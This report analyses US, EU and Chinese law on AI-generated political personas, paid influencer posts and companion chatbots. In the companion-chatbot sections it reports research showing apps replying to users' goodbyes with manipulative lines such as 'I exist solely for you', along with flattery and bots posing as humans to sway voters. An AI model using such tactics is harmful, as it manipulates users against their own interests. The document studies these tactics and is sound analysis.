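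Congress or the FEC could close the gap for paid posts. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced a bill on influencer payments in July 2026, but it had not received a vote when Fortune (2026) reported on it in August. Outside groups have asked the FEC to act on its own, but it cannot make rules or impose penalties without a quorum. As of August, it had lacked one for more than a year, according to Greenwood (2026) in *California's Top Politics Watchdog on AI and Influencers*.

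### Fake candidates and fake supporters

The FEC also declined to write a rule on AI. The advocacy group Public Citizen had asked for one, but in September 2024 the agency answered that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology used. *The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026) points out that this leaves no uniform federal duty to tell voters that AI made or altered a political message.

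The ban on misrepresentation is narrow. Candidates and the people who work for them may not pretend to speak for a rival candidate or party in a way that damages that rival. Nobody may pretend to speak for a candidate or party to raise money. A group independent of every candidate can therefore publish a damaging fake of a politician without breaking the ban, as long as it does not ask for donations. Lena's video clearly does not break the ban, because the persona poses as a voter and does not claim to speak for anyone else.

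States have done more. By June 2026, 31 of them had laws on election deepfakes, and 28 generally required a disclosure on synthetic political media. Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland prohibits them all year. States passed most of these laws in response to videos that showed real candidates saying things they never said, and many of the laws define a deepfake by its resemblance to a real person, which Lena does not have.

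A fabricated supporter may still deceive voters more effectively than a fake video of a candidate. If a video shows a Senate candidate celebrating a terrorist attack, the candidate will deny it within hours and reporters will look for the original footage. Nobody has a similar reason to check whether Lena's mother ever worked at the plant. But the lie is smaller, because a voter who believes it is misled about Lena and perhaps not about Ruiz, who may well have visited the plant.

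### California and the Steyer videos

California regulates personas like Lena more directly, though only in campaigns for state and local office. Its rules would apply if Ruiz were running for governor but not if she were running for Congress. Under a 2023 state law, anyone a committee pays to post in support of a candidate must disclose the payment. Texas adopted a similar rule in 2024.

The 2026 race for governor tested California's law. Tom Steyer, a billionaire Democrat, paid dozens of creators to post favourably about his campaign, according to *California will fine paid political posts $5,000* (Stan, 2026). LAist reports that the campaign was also paying more than $870,000 to a digital agency that recruited creators to post daily videos about him. The agency's listing first offered $10 a video, then later offered $1,000 a month and added an instruction to disclose the payments.

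The state's campaign watchdog, the Fair Political Practices Commission, opened an inquiry into one video, whose creator had received $10,000 from the campaign and had not disclosed it. Two influencers who supported a rival, Xavier Becerra, filed the complaint and later filed another about many more posts. The commission closed the case without fines. This is poor evidence that the posts were lawful, because the 2023 law exempted people from penalties for leaving out the disclaimer. The commission could only ask a court to order them to add it, which can take months, and people may have voted by then.

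On 19 September 2026, Newsom signed AB 1130, which removes that exemption and should take effect on 1 January 2027. The text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1130* (2026), suggests the wording "The author was paid by", followed by the committee's name and number. If the disclaimer is missing, the creator and the committee are jointly liable for fines of up to $5,000 per violation, so the commission can collect the whole amount from either.

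Joint liability matters because a campaign can have far more money than the creators it pays. A creator who earned $10 for an unlabelled video could be fined $5,000. The $870,000 that the campaign was paying one agency would have covered 174 such fines. The commission will do more to change campaigns' behaviour if it pursues the committees, which also know the law better than individual creators do. The law requires committees to warn the people they pay, and to mark these payments on their campaign reports as paid third-party posts.

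Lena's operators could avoid the new disclaimer if Ruiz's campaign bought Lena from the agency and paid a contractor to run the account. The videos would then appear on the committee's own profile, and AB 1130 does not apply to content on "the committee's own website, profile, or landing page". Other state rules would probably require the committee's name on the profile page, but few people visit that page when a video reaches them in a feed. The exemption makes sense for an account called "Ruiz for Governor", and the legislature could limit it to accounts that obviously belong to a campaign.

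The disclaimer would also mislead viewers when the author does not exist, because anyone who read that "the author was paid" would conclude that a real woman took money to tell the story of her mother. A separate statute, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024), addresses this by requiring committees to label political advertisements that contain realistic images, audio or video made or substantially altered with AI. The agency's video would probably need both labels, which together would give voters most of the information they need. The teacher's identical video would need neither, unless she spent at least $1,000 a year supporting candidates, which would make her a committee.

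### Why *Kohls v. Bonta* matters

California had also tried to restrict deceptive political content itself, and lost in court. The First Amendment does not protect a false testimonial for a serum, but it has no blanket exception for false political speech. An official who could punish political falsehoods would be judging claims about their own party and its opponents, and would be tempted to favor their own party.

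The Supreme Court extended this protection to lies in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed at a meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The Court struck down the law that made such claims a crime, but accepted that the government may punish lies told to obtain money or other benefits. Whoever invented Jessica Foster's military career could rely on *Alvarez*, at least until the account used that career to sell something.

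A law that restricts political speech because of its content normally has to survive strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The government must show that the restriction serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way to serve it.

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock campaign video in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and in September he signed several bills on AI and elections. Kohls immediately sued over two of them in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

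AB 2839 banned people from knowingly and maliciously distributing materially deceptive content about candidates in the 120 days before an election, if it was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Candidates, officials and anyone who had received the content could sue. Parody was lawful only with a label at least as large as the largest text in the video. In Kohls's case, the label would have filled most of the screen.

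In October 2024 Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked nearly all of AB 2839, and in August 2025 he held that it violated the First Amendment. He accepted that California had an important interest in honest elections, but found that the law reached far beyond defamation and fraud. The state had not shown that milder measures would fail, including counter-speech, in which other people expose and answer the fake. He also found that the label required for parody was so large that it obscured the joke.

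Mendez struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, for a different reason. He held that Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, overrides that requirement. He therefore did not need to decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment.

The strongest objection to the ruling is that counter-speech needs at least a day or two to work, and a convincing fake can appear the evening before a vote. That is a good argument for a narrow law covering the last few days before a vote and false statements about how, when or where to vote. But AB 2839 covered four months and any content that might damage a candidate, which includes most successful satire.

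Other bans remain in force, though courts have not clearly upheld them. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban but did not decide whether it was constitutional. The judge found that Kohls, who had also sued there, faced little risk under the ban because he labelled his videos as parody, and that the other plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to ask for urgent relief.

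### The disclosure duties that survive

Courts much more readily uphold rules that require a campaign to identify itself. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed companies and unions to spend unlimited sums on independent political advertising, but eight of the nine justices upheld the requirement that these ads name their sponsor. Knowing who is speaking helps voters decide how much weight to give the message, and a notice does not stop anyone from speaking. Under the test for these rules, called exacting scrutiny, a rule must be substantially related to an important government interest and fit that interest reasonably closely. In 2023, the federal appeals court that covers California applied this test and declined to block a San Francisco rule requiring committees to name their main donors, and those donors' own donors, in their advertisements.

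AB 1130 rests on the same reasoning and should be safe. California's AI label, which Kohls did not challenge, is a little more vulnerable legally. It discloses how an advertisement was made, and the commission's chair, Adam Silver, has acknowledged to Greenwood that it affects speech. They discussed research by the American Association of Political Consultants, which found that an AI disclaimer makes some voters trust an otherwise identical advertisement less. Consultants also complain about having to label harmless uses, such as stock photographs.

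Experiments with written policy messages found no such loss of persuasive power. The effect may depend on the format, or people may trust a video less but still be persuaded by it. A court could treat the consultants' finding as proof that voters care about the information, or as proof that the label penalises honest campaigns. California can most easily defend the label on Lena's video, because it corrects a false impression about who is speaking.

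Linzer and colleagues cite a July 2026 survey in which 48% of respondents said campaigns should not be allowed to pay influencers to promote candidates, even if they disclose the payments. But a ban on these payments would face the objection the Supreme Court raised in *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), when it struck down Colorado's ban on paying people to collect petition signatures. The Court reasoned that Colorado's ban reduced the number of voices carrying a political message.

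The retired teacher has the strongest constitutional protection of anyone in the example. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with her because anonymity protects people with unpopular opinions from retaliation. Under that ruling, a state could not easily make the teacher reveal her name.

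A state might be able to make the teacher disclose that Lena is artificial. McIntyre withheld her name but did not invent a person to support her position, and a small label reading "computer-generated person" would leave the teacher anonymous. No court has decided this question. The label would still force words into a private citizen's political speech, so a state would need evidence that fabricated supporters do real damage, and a wide exception for personas that nobody could mistake for a human.

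### The European regulation

The European Union's law on political advertising is much broader than that of the United States, where the First Amendment limits regulation. Regulation (EU) 2024/900 has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It treats a message as political advertising if it is made by or on behalf of a political actor, such as a party or candidate, unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts if it is both liable and designed to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or legislation.

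In each case, the message must normally be provided for payment, through in-house activities, or as part of a political advertising campaign. Including in-house activities closes the gap that AB 1130 leaves. If Ruiz's party in Europe owned Lena and its own staff made the videos, the videos would still be political advertising.

Every political advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. Where relevant, the label must identify the election and disclose that the sponsor has used targeting. It must also lead to a fuller notice with details such as the amount spent and the source of the money. In the three months before an election, companies may not sell political advertising services to sponsors from outside the EU. Fines can reach 6% of a sponsor's annual budget or a company's worldwide turnover.

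The limits on personal data go further than any American rule. A sponsor or platform may use personal data to target political advertisements online only if it collected the data from the person concerned and obtained explicit consent to use it for political advertising. Profiling based on special categories of data, which include political opinions, is forbidden even with consent. Nobody may target people known to be at least a year below voting age.

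The teacher's video is probably outside the regulation, which does not cover political opinions that people express in a personal capacity. The opinion is the teacher's, even if Lena has no personal capacity in which to hold one, and the teacher would be just as free to publish it under a pen name. If the teacher ran forty such personas with a shared script, it would be harder to call that personal expression.

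In response to the regulation, Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the rules took full effect, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both blamed legal uncertainty, especially over the broad definition of political advertising, which covers issues as well as candidates. A charity's advertisement about a climate bill can count as political, and a platform would have to identify every such advertisement among the millions it handles each day.

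The companies could probably have complied at some cost, and political advertising earns them little, so their withdrawal doesn't prove the rules unworkable. It still affects voters and candidates. A new party can no longer buy ads on Facebook, while a politician with a million followers can still post there for free. Hiring influencers also becomes more attractive. Their posts need the same European label, but a platform that sells no political advertising may not notice them. In the United States, TikTok forbids paid political content, but Linzer and colleagues report that campaigns hired creators to post there anyway.

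### Whether a conversation is an advertisement

Political advertising law is written for messages that exist before anyone sees them, so that officials can inspect them and they can carry a label. When a language model answers Lena's private messages, it writes a new text for each voter on the spot. *AI Bots Are Impersonating Political Candidates In Midterm Text Message Campaigns* (Prior, 2026) reports that American campaigns already hold such conversations by text message with thousands of potential voters at once.

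Under federal law, the private chats probably don't need the notice, because nobody has paid a platform to place them. The nearest rule covers email and requires a committee to identify itself when it sends more than 500 substantially similar messages. For post and phone calls, FEC rules treat messages as similar if they differ only in details such as the recipient's name or home town. Lena's replies would differ in substance, since one voter asks about rents and the next about the plant. The better the software adapts to each voter, the weaker the legal case for requiring a notice, though voters would want the opposite. A chatbot on the campaign's own website would at least appear on a page that carries a notice.

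An older California law fits better. Since 2019, it has prohibited using a bot on a large platform to influence a vote while deliberately misleading people about its artificial identity to deceive them about the content of the conversation. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot avoids liability. If the campaign made no such disclosure, Lena's replies about her mother's job would be a good test of this law. But the law does not require a bot to name its sponsor, and experiments on how people react to chatbots suggest that knowing the sponsor is more useful than knowing that the account is a bot.

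The European definition covers dissemination "by any means", which seems broad enough to include a chat. The campaign could meet the labelling duty with a permanent line above the conversation. The data rules are harder to meet. If a woman mentions her rent, and the model infers from this that she leans left and chooses its arguments to suit, it is arguably profiling her by her political opinions, which is unlawful even with her consent. It probably isn't profiling her if it only answers her question about rents. The regulation defines targeting as addressing an advertisement to particular people, and it is unclear whether that includes adapting an argument during a conversation the voter began.

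A general-purpose chatbot that answers a neutral question about two candidates is not advertising for either. If a campaign paid the developer to favour one of them, the chatbot's answers would clearly be political advertising under EU law. They might also count if the developer favoured that candidate for its own reasons, because the EU regulation covers in-house messages designed to influence a vote. Proving that the answers were designed to do so would require the developer's instructions or training records.

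There is a respectable case for not regulating conversations. A volunteer who argues on a doorstep doesn't have to wear a legal notice, and American courts give such exchanges their strongest protection. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down a Colorado rule that made petition circulators wear name badges, partly because a badge exposes people to harassment when tempers are highest.

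That reasoning does not apply well to Lena. She is software, so an angry neighbour cannot recognise her, and a line reading "AI account paid for by Ruiz for Congress" identifies an organisation that already files public reports. A doorstep volunteer, by contrast, speaks to perhaps fifty people in an evening and usually says who sent her. The sensible rule is to treat a conversation as advertising when a campaign, or anyone it pays, runs the software. A notice at the start, repeated whenever the voter asks who is speaking, would be enough. Keeping every conversation for public inspection, as an advertising archive would, is a worse idea because it would put voters' opinions on file.

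In the table below, Ruiz is running for Congress under federal law, for governor under California law and for the European Parliament under EU law. The table includes California's new penalties but not the separate labels that the EU's AI Act may require.

| Version | US federal law | California law | EU Regulation 2024/900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign pays for Lena's video | Usually no notice on the post, but the campaign reports the spending | Payment disclaimer and probably an AI label, with fines of up to $5,000 | Label naming the sponsor, and strict limits on targeting |
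| Unpaid supporter posts the video | No notice | No notice, unless she spends enough to become a committee | Probably not political advertising |
| Campaign's software replies to voters privately | Probably no notice | May not pass as human to deceive voters | Probably political advertising, with limits on profiling |

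## Companion chatbots and the laws written for them

Legislators wrote most laws on influence before chatbots became common, so regulators have to stretch them to cover conversations. Companion chatbots, which developers design to maintain a personal or emotional relationship with a user, are an exception because California, New York and China have written rules specifically for them.

### Influence without argument

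Suppose the runner also uses a companion app and talks most evenings to a character called Max. The app stores what she tells it, so Max can ask how her sister's operation went. Max also praises even her slowest runs. One night, after two months, she types that she is going to bed. Max replies that it hates being left alone, and she stays for another ten minutes.

The reply contains no argument about whether she should stay. It works because she has come to care how Max reacts. Like the father's guilt trip about New York, the plea is not hidden, so Sunstein's account of manipulation fits it better than the one from Susser and colleagues.

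Companies have a commercial reason to encourage users to become attached to their chatbots. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, all of which bring in more when people stay longer. Training on human feedback can also encourage flattery.

Users can become strongly attached to companion chatbots. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, some users reported something like grief. But attachment can also help. Earlier research by De Freitas found that AI companions reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. A law that prevented all attachment would also remove that benefit.

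### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, giving the software a signal that they are about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

The researchers tested how six apps respond when a user says goodbye: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers classified each reply as using one of six manipulative tactics or none.

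The share of replies judged manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion can evidently work without them.

The definition of manipulation was broad enough to include suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might do innocently. This was the most common tactic, but without it the average would still be about a quarter. It is also unclear who is responsible for the replies, because users write many of the characters on these apps, and De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the tactics came from training, developers' instructions or something else.

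The researchers then tested whether five of the tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, then send a farewell. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app, read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

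| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

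The promise of "one more thing" kept people talking by making them curious, while the other replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely. One person reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

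Guilt did not explain any of the effects, but these people had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Guilt might matter more to the runner after two months with Max. Curiosity works without that history, since in another experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one.

The ratings suggest that competition will not solve the problem. People who read the possessive or needy replies were much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. Replies that promised one more thing kept people longest and caused no such backlash, although people rated them as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that cares about its reputation would therefore drop the possessive and needy replies but keep promising one more thing.

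The delay was short, at most 82 seconds more than after a neutral goodbye. Someone who said goodbye every night and stayed that much longer each time would lose about eight hours a year, which is too little to count as significant harm under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. The more serious worry is the effect of months of attachment on a lonely person or a child, but De Freitas and colleagues did not test long relationships or adolescents.

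Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. A complaint is weaker evidence than an experiment, but the lawsuit could make public internal records that outside researchers cannot obtain.

### Laws that require notices

The first American laws on companion chatbots do not forbid any of the tactics in the farewell study. New York's law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), took effect on 5 November 2025. An operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and every three hours if it continues. The operator must also make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis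 service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could take it for a human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always make this disclosure, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Operators must also have a crisis procedure and publish it. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

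Unlike New York, California lets people injured by a violation sue and recover their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. BillTrack50's *Companion chatbots* (2025) summarizes an earlier version of the bill that included a duty to prevent unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive use. The legislature dropped that duty, which was the part of the bill closest to a ban on manipulation.

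Notices would do little for the runner, because she already knows that Max is software and her conversations never last three hours. The participants in the farewell experiment also knew they were talking to an AI, and they stayed anyway. The crisis procedures are easier to justify, because people confide in companions and a referral can help whether or not the chatbot has manipulated anyone.

California added stricter rules for minors in September 2026. A new law limits how long they can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). OpenAI supported the law, which the legislature named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

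### New York's ban on emotional appeals to minors

On 28 October 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. Several are ways of creating attachment. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, make emotional appeals, suggest that it has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user, or bring up the user's feelings unprompted. It also may not encourage the user to keep conversations secret.

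The law does not require proof that a feature changed anyone's behaviour or caused harm. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

The message "I exist solely for you" would plainly break this law if a chatbot sent it to a fifteen-year-old. The promise of one more thing is harder to classify because it appeals to curiosity more than emotion. The phrase "I want" might suggest a human feeling, but people use it so loosely that a court could disagree. The attorney general can ban further features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, but that power might not cover a hook that does neither.

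The list also covers some helpful behaviour. A tutoring chatbot that can discuss other subjects could not use what a pupil told it last week about her dyslexia, because the law forbids using health information from an earlier session. If she asked which of two poems it preferred, it could not give a personal opinion, and telling her it was a "great question" might count as flattery.

The law may also affect adults, because an operator must check a user's age by an approved method before offering the listed features, and cannot offer them to known minors. A user's word that they are an adult is not enough. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that at least one approved method must not rely on government identification. A company that does not want to check ages would have to remove the features for everyone.

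### China's measures

China's rules forbid manipulation of adults as well as children. Five government agencies issued the rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, on 10 April. They apply to services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating.

In City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 8 forbids providers to pander to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships are damaged. It also forbids providers to use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Article 10 forbids providers to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service.

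Article 19 comes closest to addressing the behavior in the farewell study. When a user asks to leave, by a button, a spoken command or a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. This covers a companion's promise of one more thing, whether or not the promise is emotional. It is unclear whether "I'm going to head off now" counts as a request to leave under the article. If only the button counts, a companion could keep urging the user to stay until the user presses it.

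Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also lists a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, a ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors, and a duty to contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life is in danger. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again once they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

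The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), equal to two days of penalties under New York's first law. The power to shut a service down matters more. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) notes that the government encourages the use of companions for older people. Article 8 also bans content that violates "socialist core values", but a democracy could adopt the exit rule without that ban.

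### When a general assistant becomes a companion

Suppose the runner deletes the companion app. She still has the general-purpose assistant that planned her training, and she begins to tell it about her day. It remembers her sister and answers warmly. Its developer advertises it for work and study.

California's law probably covers this assistant, because it applies to systems *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. The law exempts bots "used only" as productivity tools, but she uses hers for company. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that, outside the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it is a companion. Before the governor signed the bill, another firm, Crowell & Moring, warned that it might even cover chatbots on company websites.

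New York's first law is narrower. It covers only systems "designed to simulate" a relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that asks the runner how she feels only if she raises the subject would be outside the definition. Even one that asks unprompted could be exempt if its developer primarily designed and marketed it for efficiency, research or technical help. So the runner could lose the law's crisis procedure because of how the developer advertises its product.

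New York's second law closes this gap for minors. It covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and provides "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes almost every chatbot. Work and customer service tools are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics, or if a business uses them internally.

China's rules exempt work assistants and question-answering services as long as they do not involve continuing emotional interaction. The runner's evening talks plausibly involve such interaction, but the text leaves unclear whether regulators should look at her use or at the service as a whole. Two scholars at Xiamen University, 董 and 汪 (2026), recommend defining the core concept with a general description and a list of examples. They also want mental state to be one of the law's criteria for identifying vulnerable users.

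| Law | Forbids manipulation | Covers the runner's assistant | Main penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | No | Probably | At least $1,000 per violation to an injured user | In force |
| New York, first law | No | Doubtful | Up to $15,000 a day | In force |
| New York, second law | Several techniques, for minors | Yes | Up to $25,000 per violation | Starts 1 January 2027 |
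| China | Yes | Depends on emotional use | Fine of up to about $30,000, or closure | In force |

### The free speech defence in *Garcia*

In the United States, bans on what a chatbot may write raise the question of whether its output is speech. A Florida court faced that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. According to Futurism, she alleged that the chatbots had emotionally and sexually abused him and that he had come to use the app obsessively.

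The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output even if it was harmful. Courts have long rejected many similar lawsuits over films, music and games. The defendants also relied on users' right to receive speech, which does not depend on whether a machine can be a speaker.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. WUFT (2025) reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". She found that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count as speech (order quoted in Nightingale). But she left open whether chatbot output is protected, and she held that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech".

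The free speech group FIRE thought Judge Conway's analysis was too cursory. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) supported an immediate appeal, which defendants have no automatic right to when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties settled before an appeals court could review the case, and Conway's order of 7 January 2026 confirmed the dismissal, according to Legal Newsline. Her earlier ruling does not bind other courts.

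According to an analysis from the think tank AEI, such settlements leave open whether a chatbot is a product or a service that delivers speech, and how to prove that it caused a suicide, which usually has many causes. If the First Amendment protects the output, most such claims would fail unless the claimant could meet the demanding test for incitement. The Supreme Court left a related question about social media feeds open in *Moody v. NetChoice*.

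New York's second law is more exposed to this defence than the laws that require notices, because it restricts output based on content by forbidding a chatbot to express opinions or make emotional appeals. The aim of protecting children would not necessarily save it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. New York could answer that a game presents a story to anyone who buys it, while a companion responds to one child and can exploit what that child has confided. An exit rule would be easier to defend because it would apply whatever the chatbot said.

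### Product or technique

Critics can object that these laws regulate a type of product rather than manipulative techniques. A shoe shop's chatbot that discusses only shoes would probably fall outside all four laws, even if it told a fifteen-year-old who was about to leave that it had one more thing to show him. Flourish has to give its users the same notices that PolyBuzz does, although the researchers found nothing manipulative in its replies.

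Defenders reply that a clear category is easier to enforce. An inspector can open a companion app, chat for three hours and see whether the notice appears. She does not have to decide whether a compliment was flattery or whether the app kept a user from going to bed. Companies also know in advance what they must build.

This reply works well for notices and crisis procedures, but the category of companion is less clear than it sounds. The runner's assistant probably counts as a companion in California but probably doesn't under New York's first law. A developer can also change whether a product counts by marketing it differently.

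Some techniques are also easier to check than the reply implies. De Freitas and colleagues tested each app with 200 goodbyes, and their two coders agreed on almost every response. They had written the categories themselves, so a regulator's staff might agree less often, especially about "You're leaving already?" But an exit rule would only require a chatbot to let people go once they have said they are leaving, so it would not need the study's six categories. It could apply to shops and general assistants as well as companions. It would need an exception for emergencies, because a goodbye can mean that someone is in danger, and the chatbot should then respond with help.
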